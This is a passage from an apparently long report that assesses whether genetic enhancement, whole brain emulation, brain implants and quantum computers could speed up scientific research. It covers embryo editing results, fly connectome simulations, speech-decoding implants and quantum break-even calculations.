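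*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply that *Nature* published alongside the calculations, argues that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. *Critical Mass*, a column in The New World that sides with the critics, adds that many genes, perhaps most, affect several traits, and that their effects depend on a person's other genes and way of life. Visscher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but point out that most genetic effects measured so far simply add together, which makes the calculation reasonable for small changes. The dispute is mainly about how much to trust the calculations before anyone can test them.

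In June 2026 a team led by the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli reported editing genes in newly fertilised human eggs and two-cell embryos. The team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, to alter a gene that affects cholesterol and others involved in making haemoglobin, sometimes in the same embryo. When the same laboratory tried an older form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos in 2020, about half of the repairs failed, and some of the failures destroyed a whole chromosome. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that the team found none of this extensive damage with base editing.

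The final version, which appeared in *Nature* in September, was less encouraging. According to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*, every cell carried the intended edit in some experiments. But the team also found unintended changes at other sites and some large deletions, though far fewer deletions than with CRISPR. Some embryos became mosaics, in which different cells carry different changes. Embryos with high levels of some editors stopped developing. Egli says the method isn't currently safe to use for having children.

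He also told Zimmer that it might be possible to edit three, four or perhaps five genes in one embryo, but that there is probably a limit. Changing both copies of five typical intelligence variants would add at most 1.5 IQ points. For now, editing would raise intelligence less than choosing between two embryos, and it is much more dangerous.

### How much room is there above us?

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded a company that screens embryos, argued in 2014 that genetic engineering could eventually produce people about 100 standard deviations above today's average. Suppose, for example, that intelligence depends on 10,000 variants, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. An average person has 5,000 helpful versions, and the standard deviation is 50, as it is for the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 ÷ 50, or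 100, standard deviations above the average. Hsu equated this with more than 1,000 IQ points, though he granted that IQ may mean nothing in that range.

Plant breeding gives the argument some support. Researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for its oil content in 1896, when it was about 5%, and their successors raised it to around 20%, far outside the range of the original plants. So a trait with many small genetic causes can change greatly. But this took about a hundred generations, and the breeders grew and measured the plants each year before selecting again. Someone who changed thousands of variants at once couldn't check the results along the way. Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for a very large change might not even be viable.

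Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations is therefore an upper limit that assumes genetic effects simply add up, and the biological limit is probably much lower. The figure still makes it plausible that human intelligence has no ceiling just above the cleverest people alive today. A tiny fraction of that gain would be enough to transform research. The harder problems are how to achieve it and how long that would take.

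### What companies sell and what the law allows

In late 2026 embryo selection is a small commercial business, and editing embryos for pregnancy is still a plan. Nucleus Genomics, founded in 2021, screens embryos for disease risks and for variants linked to height and intelligence. Geneticists have criticised its IQ predictions as inaccurate, according to Zimmer. The company's chief clinical officer co-authored Egli's study, and the company will support the next stage. That stage needs private money because the US government doesn't fund research on human embryos.

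Another New York company, Origin Genomics, wants to edit genes that cause disease. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, published in Biopolitical Times by a group that campaigns against embryo editing, argues that such coverage makes edited babies seem closer than they are. Egli's final results support that criticism.

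Medical opinion is cautious even about selecting embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, published in September 2026, examined scores for breast cancer risk and found only modest differences between most embryos. It advises against using polygenic screening on its own in routine care.

The law restricts embryo editing much more widely than embryo selection. Many countries allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease, which rules out selection for intelligence, but the United States has no such rule. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly permitted it. The US Congress has repeatedly barred regulators from considering trials of embryo editing. China imprisoned He Jiankui for three years after he announced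 the first edited babies in 2018.

Laws may change if the methods work. Few people approved of IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and approval rose sharply afterwards. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than anywhere else, and they suggest that other countries might feel pressure to follow if India went ahead.

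### A round takes a generation

One round of the loop takes 20 to 30 years, mostly because the child has to grow up. Choosing an embryo takes days, and even ten rounds of iterated selection might take only five years, but someone conceived in early 2027 would not finish a doctorate until about 2055. Better genetics does not shorten childhood or training. A cautious society would take longer, because it would wait to see how the first children turned out before having many more. The bioethicist Ana Iltis told Zimmer that some harms of editing might not show until after birth.

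Because each round takes so long, it must produce a large gain to speed up progress. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep the overall economy growing at a steady rate, which amounts to a 3.8-fold increase over 25 years. If every family used IVF and embryo selection, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. Even if research depended entirely on such people, selection would do little more than keep growth at its present rate if all other inputs stayed fixed. With 10% of families taking part, it would fall far short of that.

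The feedback is weak too. Better geneticists could improve the score, but a score as good as the one Shulman and Bostrom assumed would only raise the gain from 7 points to 11.5. Strengthening the feedback further would require a new method, such as iterated selection.

A sufficiently powerful method could overcome the delay. Each generation would have to multiply research effort 11-fold to match a loop that adds 10% a year, and about 700-fold to match one that adds 30%. An 11-fold gain is imaginable if iterated selection works and many families use it, but a 700-fold gain would probably require minds well outside the present human range. Even then, progress would come in jumps a generation apart, and each jump would need enough willing parents.

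The first such generation might matter mainly for its inventions in other fields. MIRI's announcement suggests that iterated selection could raise intelligence enough to change how AI development turns out, though MIRI is unsure whether for better or worse. Smarter people might be wiser about the risks, but they might also speed up AI in general more than safety work, which MIRI thinks is harder to divide among many researchers. Either effect would come too late if machines overtook human researchers before the 2050s.

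## Could brain emulation or brain–computer interfaces speed up progress?

Supporters of whole brain emulation usually imagine emulating an adult who already has skills. If it worked, anyone with enough computers could have a second expert as soon as a file finished copying. Genetic enhancement would take nearly thirty years to produce an expert, because the person would first have to grow up and learn those skills.

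The standard plan is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from a workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which also reproduces the inner workings that make the system do it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

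Engineers could in principle emulate a brain without understanding intelligence. They would need an inventory of its parts and the rules for how each part affects the others. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that this is feasible only if brains have some scale below which the details stop mattering. An old games console has such a scale, since a program can imitate it without modelling the electrons in its chips.

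### From a brain to a program

The roadmap has three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes, which destroys it. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain contains about 10²¹ blocks of that size. At one byte each, the images would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.
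2. **Reconstruction.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimates how each cell behaves. The result is a database much smaller than the images.
3. **Simulation.** A computer updates the state of every neuron at least a thousand times a second. It also runs a simulated body and surroundings, which need little computing power by comparison.

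The cost of the third step depends on how much detail matters. Most people at the workshop expected the answer to lie somewhere in this table:

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' signals and connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Also electrical states within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
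| Also concentrations of chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |

The years are for processing power, and the ranges reflect different trends in computer prices. Spending a billion dollars would bring the dates forward by 11 to 19 years. With that budget, the slower price trend put the first row in 2023, and Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, reached 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the second row's level of detail is sufficient.

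Memory has since become a tighter constraint than computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one top AI chip can calculate fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has only 0.288 terabytes. By the roadmap's lowest figure, simulating a human brain would require the memory of about 28,000 such chips, which would cost roughly a billion dollars.

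### Hanson's economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes how cheap brain emulations, which he calls "ems", would change the economy. An employer trains one em to do a job and copies it a million times. The copies compete for work until wages fall to about the cost of running a copy, and ems replace humans in most jobs. Labour is then no longer scarce, because manufacturers can build more computers to run more workers. Hanson expects such an economy to double every month or even every few weeks, an estimate based partly on the size of past jumps in growth. In an essay for Angle Journal (2015), he says the change could take less than a decade.

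This is a self-copying factory that also makes its own workers. If the copying time stays at one month, growth is exponential, but about 180 times faster than today's doubling every 15 years or so. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one doubling. Over ten doublings, or ten calendar months, such an em would experience at least a thousand years. A reviewer on Econlib (2016) accepts emulation for the sake of argument but still complains that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous".

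The forecast depends on copies being cheap, fast and faithful to the original. Running a copy would be expensive, even though copying the file would be cheap. A billion dollars of chips that last five years costs about a thousand times as much per year as a well-paid scientist. The same chips could do dozens of times more calculation than the first row of the table requires, so the em might run dozens of times faster than a person, if data could move between the chips quickly enough. At that speed, the em would cost perhaps twenty or thirty times as much as a human for the same amount of thinking.

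According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson's scenario needs cheap computers, cheap scanners and good models of brain cells. If cheap computers arrived last, the first ems would be few and expensive. If cell models came last, which now looks more likely, hardware would already have become cheap and plentiful enough to run many copies, and the change could be abrupt.

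According to a summary of one of his talks on *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects some ems to think up to a thousand times faster than humans. Making researchers faster speeds up research more than adding researchers does. In Jones's model, if λ, the exponent for duplicated work, is 0.7, a thousand times as many researchers make discoveries only 126 times as fast. If the existing researchers all thought a thousand times faster, they would make discoveries a thousand times as fast, provided nothing else held them up.

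But experiments do slow researchers down. A one-day experiment would feel like 2.7 years to an em running at that speed. Factories would cause delays too. A modern chip takes about three months to manufacture, so if the economy doubled monthly, it would be eight times larger by the time a chip started today was finished. Fast minds might invent quicker ways to make things, but the estimate of monthly doubling depends on factories at least as much as on minds.

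Ems might also create a feedback loop by improving the chips they run on. Each doubling of chip density has needed about 15% more research effort than the last. If each doubling also halved the cost of running an em, the same budget would support twice as many researchers. That gives a loop strength of about 5, far above the threshold. The same calculation applies to any software that could do a chip designer's job. Each round of improvement would still have to wait for new production machines and plants. The ems also might not become cleverer, since a working emulation might not reveal how a brain produces intelligence.

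### What the fly simulations can do

Faithfulness is the most doubtful of Hanson's three requirements, and most of the evidence comes from animals. Researchers start from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Best map | Behaviour in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, first in 1986 | Basic movements |
| Fruit fly | about 166,700 | Whole central nervous system, 2026 | Feeding responses, grooming, some walking |
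| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex: 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | No whole-brain emulation |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex: 16,000 neurons, 104 of them fully checked | No whole-brain emulation |

The newest of these maps, of a male fruit fly, appeared in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It took ten years and 44 person-years of checking by hand, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Unlike an earlier map of a female fly's brain, it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

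Even a crude model of a fly's brain can reproduce some of what a fly does. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the brain of a female fly, giving every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed also became active.

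In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected a model of this kind to a virtual body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that the virtual fly can't form a memory because these connections never change. The female map also has no nerve cord, so Eon's engineers had to link the brain to the legs in some other way.

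Soon after the male fly map came out, hobbyists had it "playing" Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. A graduate student built the Minecraft version in two days with the help of GPT-6 Astra. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one song and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible learning program on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior. Mineault says that getting the full loop to run in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

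### The gap to a human brain

A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly's nervous system. People checked the male fly map at a rate of about 3,800 neurons per person-year. At that rate, checking a human brain would take about 23 million person-years. Human neurons are also much larger and more tangled than a fly's.

Better software could shrink that number greatly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent AI methods cut key tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Mapping a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Another fall of the same proportion would cut that to about $50 billion, which is less than each of the largest technology companies plans to spend on equipment in a year. Fewer than 500 people in the world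 work directly on brain emulation, so more effort might also bring quick gains.

Missing biology is a harder problem than size. A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily the receiving cell fires. It also leaves out most of the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Researchers could work out some of this by recording living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. In mice, the largest cover about a million neurons, or 1%.

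The strongest reason for caution is that no one has completely emulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models on ten dimensions, none did well on all of them.

Flies are also an unusually favourable case because their brains are wired in much the same way from one fly to the next, and the wiring largely determines what a circuit does. Mineault notes that learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex. In Hanson's scenario, employers would pay for what a worker has learned and for the ability to keep learning, both of which the fly models lack.

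### What brain implants read and write

Brain–computer interfaces avoid the copying problem by connecting a computer to a living brain. The most advanced implants decode attempted speech. Surgeons place electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls the muscles of the mouth and throat. When a paralysed person tries to talk, neurons there still fire in patterns that correspond to speech sounds, and software turns these patterns into likely words. The implants detect attempted movements, so they are a long way from reading thoughts in general.

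The best evidence from daily life comes from Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He used a brain implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for almost two years. Nature Asia reports that he produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and that word accuracy exceeded 99% in structured tests. Accuracy was lower in everyday use, where he rated 79% of sentences as correct or mostly correct and was able to fix another 13%, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he is back in full-time work.

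| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Best speech implant before 2023 | 18 |
| Speech implants in 2023 trials | 60–80 |
| Harrell's implant at home | 56 |
| Typing | about 50 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 |
| Silent reading | about 240 |

The first two figures and the figure for ordinary speech come from Freethink's *Paralyzed woman able to speak again, thanks to brain-avatar interface*. Implants now produce words as fast as an average typist, and at between a third and half the speed of speech.

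Decoding inner speech, which people imagine without trying to move, could be faster. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* gives a rate of 120 to 150 words a minute for a 2025 Stanford study. However, with a large vocabulary, even the study's best result had about a quarter of the words wrong. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that the Davis team has turned brain signals into a voice without producing text first, which allowed a trained singer with ALS to sing a scale.

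Writing to the brain is much cruder than reading from it, and no implant can write a fact or a sentence. Electrodes pass small currents that make nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve this way, with about twenty electrodes, and have given hearing to roughly a million people. In 2021 researchers in Pittsburgh sent touch signals from a robotic arm into a paralysed man's cortex, which halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects. Other groups have made blind volunteers see patterns of dots.

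### Does bandwidth limit research?

Even a perfect implant might do little for a healthy scientist. Suppose a researcher writes 200,000 words a year, including emails and code. At 50 words a minute, the typing takes 67 hours, or just under 4% of an 1,800-hour year. An implant that made writing instantaneous would give a one-time increase in output of about 4%. Harrell also spent most of his time on the system doing things other than producing words. Almost two million words at 56 a minute take about 600 hours, a sixth of the 3,800 hours he used it. He presumably spent the rest listening, reading and thinking.

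Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* about sending information into the brain. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, far more than anyone can make sense of. A faster connection wouldn't help unless the parts of the brain that extract meaning also became faster. Sending ideas directly from one brain to another would also require translation, because each brain stores knowledge in its own way, and language already provides that translation.

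Supporters reply that faster interfaces would matter more if AI systems did most of the work, because a researcher might then spend most of the day reading their results and telling them what to do next. If those tasks filled half the day, an interface that doubled the speed of both would raise output by a third. Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics (2026), describes its device as "the world's most sophisticated conduit between human intention and AI" and expects users to be able to question and control AI models more effectively. The company is also studying the brain activity that comes before speech. If an AI system could detect a scientist's doubts before the scientist had put them into words, it would have information that the scientist couldn't provide by typing.

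Brain–computer interfaces could make people more useful partners for AI, but that is only a weak reason to expect runaway progress. Reading an AI system's work is slow mainly because people have to understand it, and an implant doesn't speed that up. The human also remains the slow part of the partnership, so the faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by asking for human approval less often.

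Implants also do little to help researchers build better implants. Much of the recent progress has come from better decoding software, which AI research would have improved anyway. New electrodes need trials and surgery. Paradromics received permission for its first long-term trial in November 2025, implanted the first device in June 2026 and announced in September that the participant could choose her own words. That is quick for a medical device, but her operation was for a serious disease. Regulators would probably ask for far more evidence of safety before allowing surgery on healthy researchers just to reduce their typing.

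## What would quantum computers speed up, and is it enough?

A quantum computer would speed up some of researchers' calculations. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits that can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. The weights, called amplitudes, can be negative as well as positive. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each extra qubit doubles the number. Fully describing 300 qubits takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

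Measuring the qubits gives a single random string of 0s and 1s, with larger-amplitude strings more likely to appear. Nobody can read out the amplitudes themselves, so a quantum computer doesn't simply try every answer at once, as popular accounts often conclude. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers add up, as waves do, before anyone measures the qubits. Mathematicians know how to do this for only some problems.

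### Fewer steps, but slower ones

*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) compares the speeds of quantum and ordinary computers. An IBM quantum computer performed about 2 million operations a second, while a good ordinary processor runs at 5 billion cycles a second. Qubits are also so error-prone that long calculations need error correction, which takes perhaps 100 physical operations for each reliable one. With error correction included, an ordinary computer is about 250,000 times faster, and the gap in operations per dollar is wider still. Choi and colleagues use a round figure of a million.

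Engineers probably can't close that gap. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US government workshop, says quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than ordinary ones, so any speedup has to come from needing fewer operations.

For a few problems, a quantum computer needs so many fewer operations that it hardly matters how slow each one is. Much of the internet's encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring 2,048-bit numbers. Choi and colleagues estimate that factoring one would take an ordinary computer about 10⁴¹ operations, and a quantum computer running Shor's 1994 algorithm between 10⁷ and 10⁸. Even if each quantum operation took a million times as long, the quantum computer would finish at least 10²⁷ times faster.

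Simulating molecules and materials may bring similar gains, because electrons, like qubits, obey quantum mechanics. An exact description on an ordinary computer can double in size with each extra place an electron could be, whereas a quantum computer needs only another qubit or two. But chemists rarely need an exact description, and good approximations exist for most molecules. Nobody has established that quantum computers have an exponential advantage across chemistry.

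Search and optimisation matter in far more fields, but quantum computers typically speed them up only quadratically. Grover's algorithm, for example, searches N possibilities in about √N steps.

### When a quadratic speedup pays

Suppose an ordinary computer checks 5 billion possibilities a second, and each quantum step takes a million times as long as one of those checks, or a fifth of a millisecond.

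| Possibilities | Ordinary computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10¹² | 3.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10¹⁴ | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10¹⁶ | 23 days | 5.6 hours |

The two machines draw level when N equals a million times √N, which happens at 10¹². Below that, the ordinary computer wins.

Searches are easy to divide among ordinary processors, so the quantum computer is less attractive than it looks in the bottom row. A thousand ordinary processors would get through 10¹⁶ possibilities in 33 minutes, and the quantum computer breaks even with them only at 10¹⁸ possibilities.

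A quantum computer also needs access to the data it searches. Choi and colleagues give the example of searching a very long string of DNA for a short sequence. Reading a string of length N into the quantum computer takes N steps, which cancels the gain unless people run many searches on the same string. Grover's algorithm is better suited to puzzles where the machine can generate the candidate answers itself. A puzzle with only 40 yes-or-no choices has about 10¹² possible answers.

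Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) made a more realistic calculation in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*. They work at Google, which builds quantum computers, and most of their assumptions favored the machines. Even so, they estimated that one basic logic operation would take 170 microseconds with error correction, compared with a third of a nanosecond on an ordinary processor. If each step of a search needs only 100 such operations, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would beat a single processor only on searches that take it more than 2.4 hours, and 3,000 processors only on searches that take it more than about a year.

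Their more practical example is simulated annealing, a common optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. For a problem with 512 variables, a step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on an ordinary one, a ratio of 63 million. The running time at which the quantum computer catches up is:

break-even time = t_Q × (S × t_Q ÷ t_C)^(1 ÷ (d − 1))

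Here t_Q and t_C are the times a quantum computer and an ordinary computer take per step, and S is the speedup the ordinary computer gets from using many processors. The exponent d is the degree of the quantum speedup (2 for quadratic, 3 for cubic and 4 for quartic).

| Speedup | S = 1 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
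| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

So a quartic speedup would be useful, but few are known, and Babbush and colleagues don't expect one for annealing. Faster error correction would also help, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of the improvement. With S at 1,000, making quantum logic a hundred times faster would cut the 880 years to 32 days, and making it a thousand times faster would cut them to under eight hours. Babbush and colleagues think a thousandfold improvement would probably take a major breakthrough.

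*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) also makes assumptions that favour quantum computers, and similarly concludes that many often-cited applications are unlikely to bring a practical advantage without much better algorithms.

### Quantum economic advantage

Choi and colleagues say a quantum computer has a quantum economic advantage on a problem if it has enough reliable qubits to run the problem and solves it faster than an ordinary computer of about the same price. Physicists usually say that a quantum computer has an advantage if it beats every ordinary computer. That is the wrong test for a buyer, who might reasonably choose a quantum computer that is slower than the best supercomputer but costs far less.

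A quantum computer has an advantage only on problems that are small enough to fit on it and large enough that it finishes them sooner than an ordinary computer. The advantage appears in the first year when some size of problem meets both conditions, and the range of suitable sizes then widens.

Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, turned three companies' road maps into dates:

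| Company | First advantage in search | First advantage in factoring | Able to factor 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| IonQ | 2030 | 2029 | 2033 |
| QuEra | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |

Mejia and colleagues think the road maps are too optimistic, particularly QuEra's. The first two columns also give the first year in which a quantum computer would be worth using for at least one problem size, and that size may not be useful.

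The assumptions about speed have little effect on the factoring dates, because a machine with enough qubits would be far ahead immediately, but they matter a lot for the search dates. IonQ's machines use trapped ions, which are accurate but slow, and Mejia and colleagues estimate that this gives them a handicap of 300 million relative to ordinary computers. If that handicap shrinks by 10% a year, it will take 54 years to reach the million assumed in the first table.

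### The hardware in late 2026

Reports of progress mostly count logical qubits. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that together store one qubit's worth of information, with regular checks to catch errors. The recent results are impressive:

- Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports that Helios, a machine made by the company Quantinuum, reached a failure rate of 0.0005%, or five errors per million operations. According to Rojas (2026), in *A Colorado machine logged five mistakes across one million operations this fall*, that is ten times better than the machine's previous best.
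- A second article, Rojas's *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (2026), describes a run on 70 logical qubits that would have kept ordinary supercomputers busy for years.
- Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran optimisation and equation-solving algorithms on error-corrected qubits. Their largest optimisation run used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), though they did not show that the whole computation was protected against errors.

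Counts of logical qubits are hard to compare because the qubits differ so much in quality. The company Infleqtion made 30 from just 80 atoms, but *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that its code can only detect errors, not correct them. When it detects one, the operator has to discard the run and start again. If each step had a 1% chance of a detected error, only about one run in 23,000 would get through a thousand steps. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed four conditions that a logical qubit should meet before anyone calls it scalable, and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) tests ten studies against them.

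Claims that quantum computers have beaten supercomputers don't always last. The workshop report describes a quantum simulation of a magnetic material that outdid brute-force methods. Others then reproduced the results on ordinary computers by making better use of the problem's structure.

Useful work needs much longer calculations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that early practical uses will need a million to a billion operations, and that chemistry, materials, code-breaking and optimisation will need a billion to a trillion. A machine that makes five errors per million operations would make about 5,000 in a billion. The error rate falls quickly as engineers use more physical qubits for each logical one, so future machines are estimated to need thousands or millions of physical qubits.

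### What chemistry needs

The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Factories make ammonia for fertiliser at high temperature and pressure, so chemists want to know how bacteria make it without either. Researchers use two models of the cluster, FeMoco-54 and the harder FeMoco-76, named for the number of electron orbitals each includes.

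Estimates of the number of qubits required range from thousands to millions. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (2026) uses the most common method of error correction and cuts the number by almost a factor of 100 from earlier work. *Enabling Chemically Accurate Quantum Phase Estimation in the Early Fault-Tolerant Regime* (2026) estimates about 440,000 qubits per processor for its larger FeMoco model. Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimate under 7,000 in *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, while Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) estimate millions in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*.

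| Estimate | FeMoco-54 | FeMoco-76 |
|---|---|---|
| *A Denser Planar Surface Code* | 89,000 qubits, about a month | 167,000 qubits, under a month |
| Kroell and colleagues | 6,808 qubits, 23.6 hours | 7,462 qubits, 3.3 days |
| Koh and colleagues | none given | 15.7 million qubits, 1.4 days |

Much of the difference comes from the assumed hardware. Kroell works at Alice & Bob, a company that builds "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main kinds of error in the qubit itself. The figure of 6,808 holds only if that kind of error is negligible, which requires a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶. If the rate is 10⁻¹¹, the number rises to about 12,000. Koh and colleagues assume trapped ions, whose error-correction cycles are a hundred times slower, and count the extra ions that link the machine's parts.

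Meanwhile, ordinary computers have caught up. Chemists showed in 2019 that ordinary computers could handle FeMoco-54, and in January 2026 *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* did the same for FeMoco-76. According to Kroell and colleagues, the calculation would ideally take less than a minute on the Frontier supercomputer, though the answer comes without a guaranteed error limit. They now treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs and don't claim it as a case of quantum advantage.

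Koh and colleagues also compared costs for seven molecular models. They priced quantum computing at $7,000 an hour, the price of reserving a 36-qubit machine today, which is very low for a machine with millions of qubits. Ordinary computing was still cheaper for six of the seven. For one ruthenium catalyst, the ordinary calculation took about 30 days on a single processor core, which costs about $30 at cloud prices. The quantum computer would need 4.8 days and cost about $800,000. The exception was FeMoco, for which the quantum computer would break even at a price between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how one extrapolates the ordinary calculation.

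Size was a poor guide to difficulty. An iron–sulphur cluster with 36 orbitals was far harder for ordinary computers than the ruthenium catalyst with 100. So there may be valuable molecules on which quantum computers would easily outperform ordinary ones, but people will have to look for them one at a time.

Ordinary methods can also go wrong without warning. Koh and colleagues found that a published energy for one enzyme model was off by about 20 times the accuracy chemists want, even though the calculation had appeared to converge. An independent check would help, but a quantum computer can't fully provide one, because it starts from an approximate state supplied by an ordinary computer and is unlikely to reach the right answer if that state is poor.

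### An attack found by AI

In November 2026, AI added to the short list of very large quantum speedups. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Governments chose these standards because they expected them to resist quantum computers.

These standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking the encryption means finding a grid point near a given position, which is extremely hard in so many dimensions. Some lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient, and the attack exploits that structure.

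The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which for lattices built from a fixed number of blocks of size n means roughly n^(log n) steps. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the number of steps by about 131,000, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps.

The standards are safe for now. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, calls the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions, which older attacks could break with vastly less computation. Stronger versions add more blocks but keep each at size 256, so the attack's better scaling with n doesn't help much. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the standards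 easier to break.

This is real progress in quantum algorithms, and AI made it without a quantum computer. It also weakens the view that nearly all large quantum speedups are already known. But AI can also remove a quantum advantage by finding better non-quantum algorithms. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions recent non-quantum attacks on structured lattices that rely on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles always take exponentially many steps. Breaking codes faster also doesn't help anyone build a better computer or discover a drug.

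### Could the gains feed back into research?

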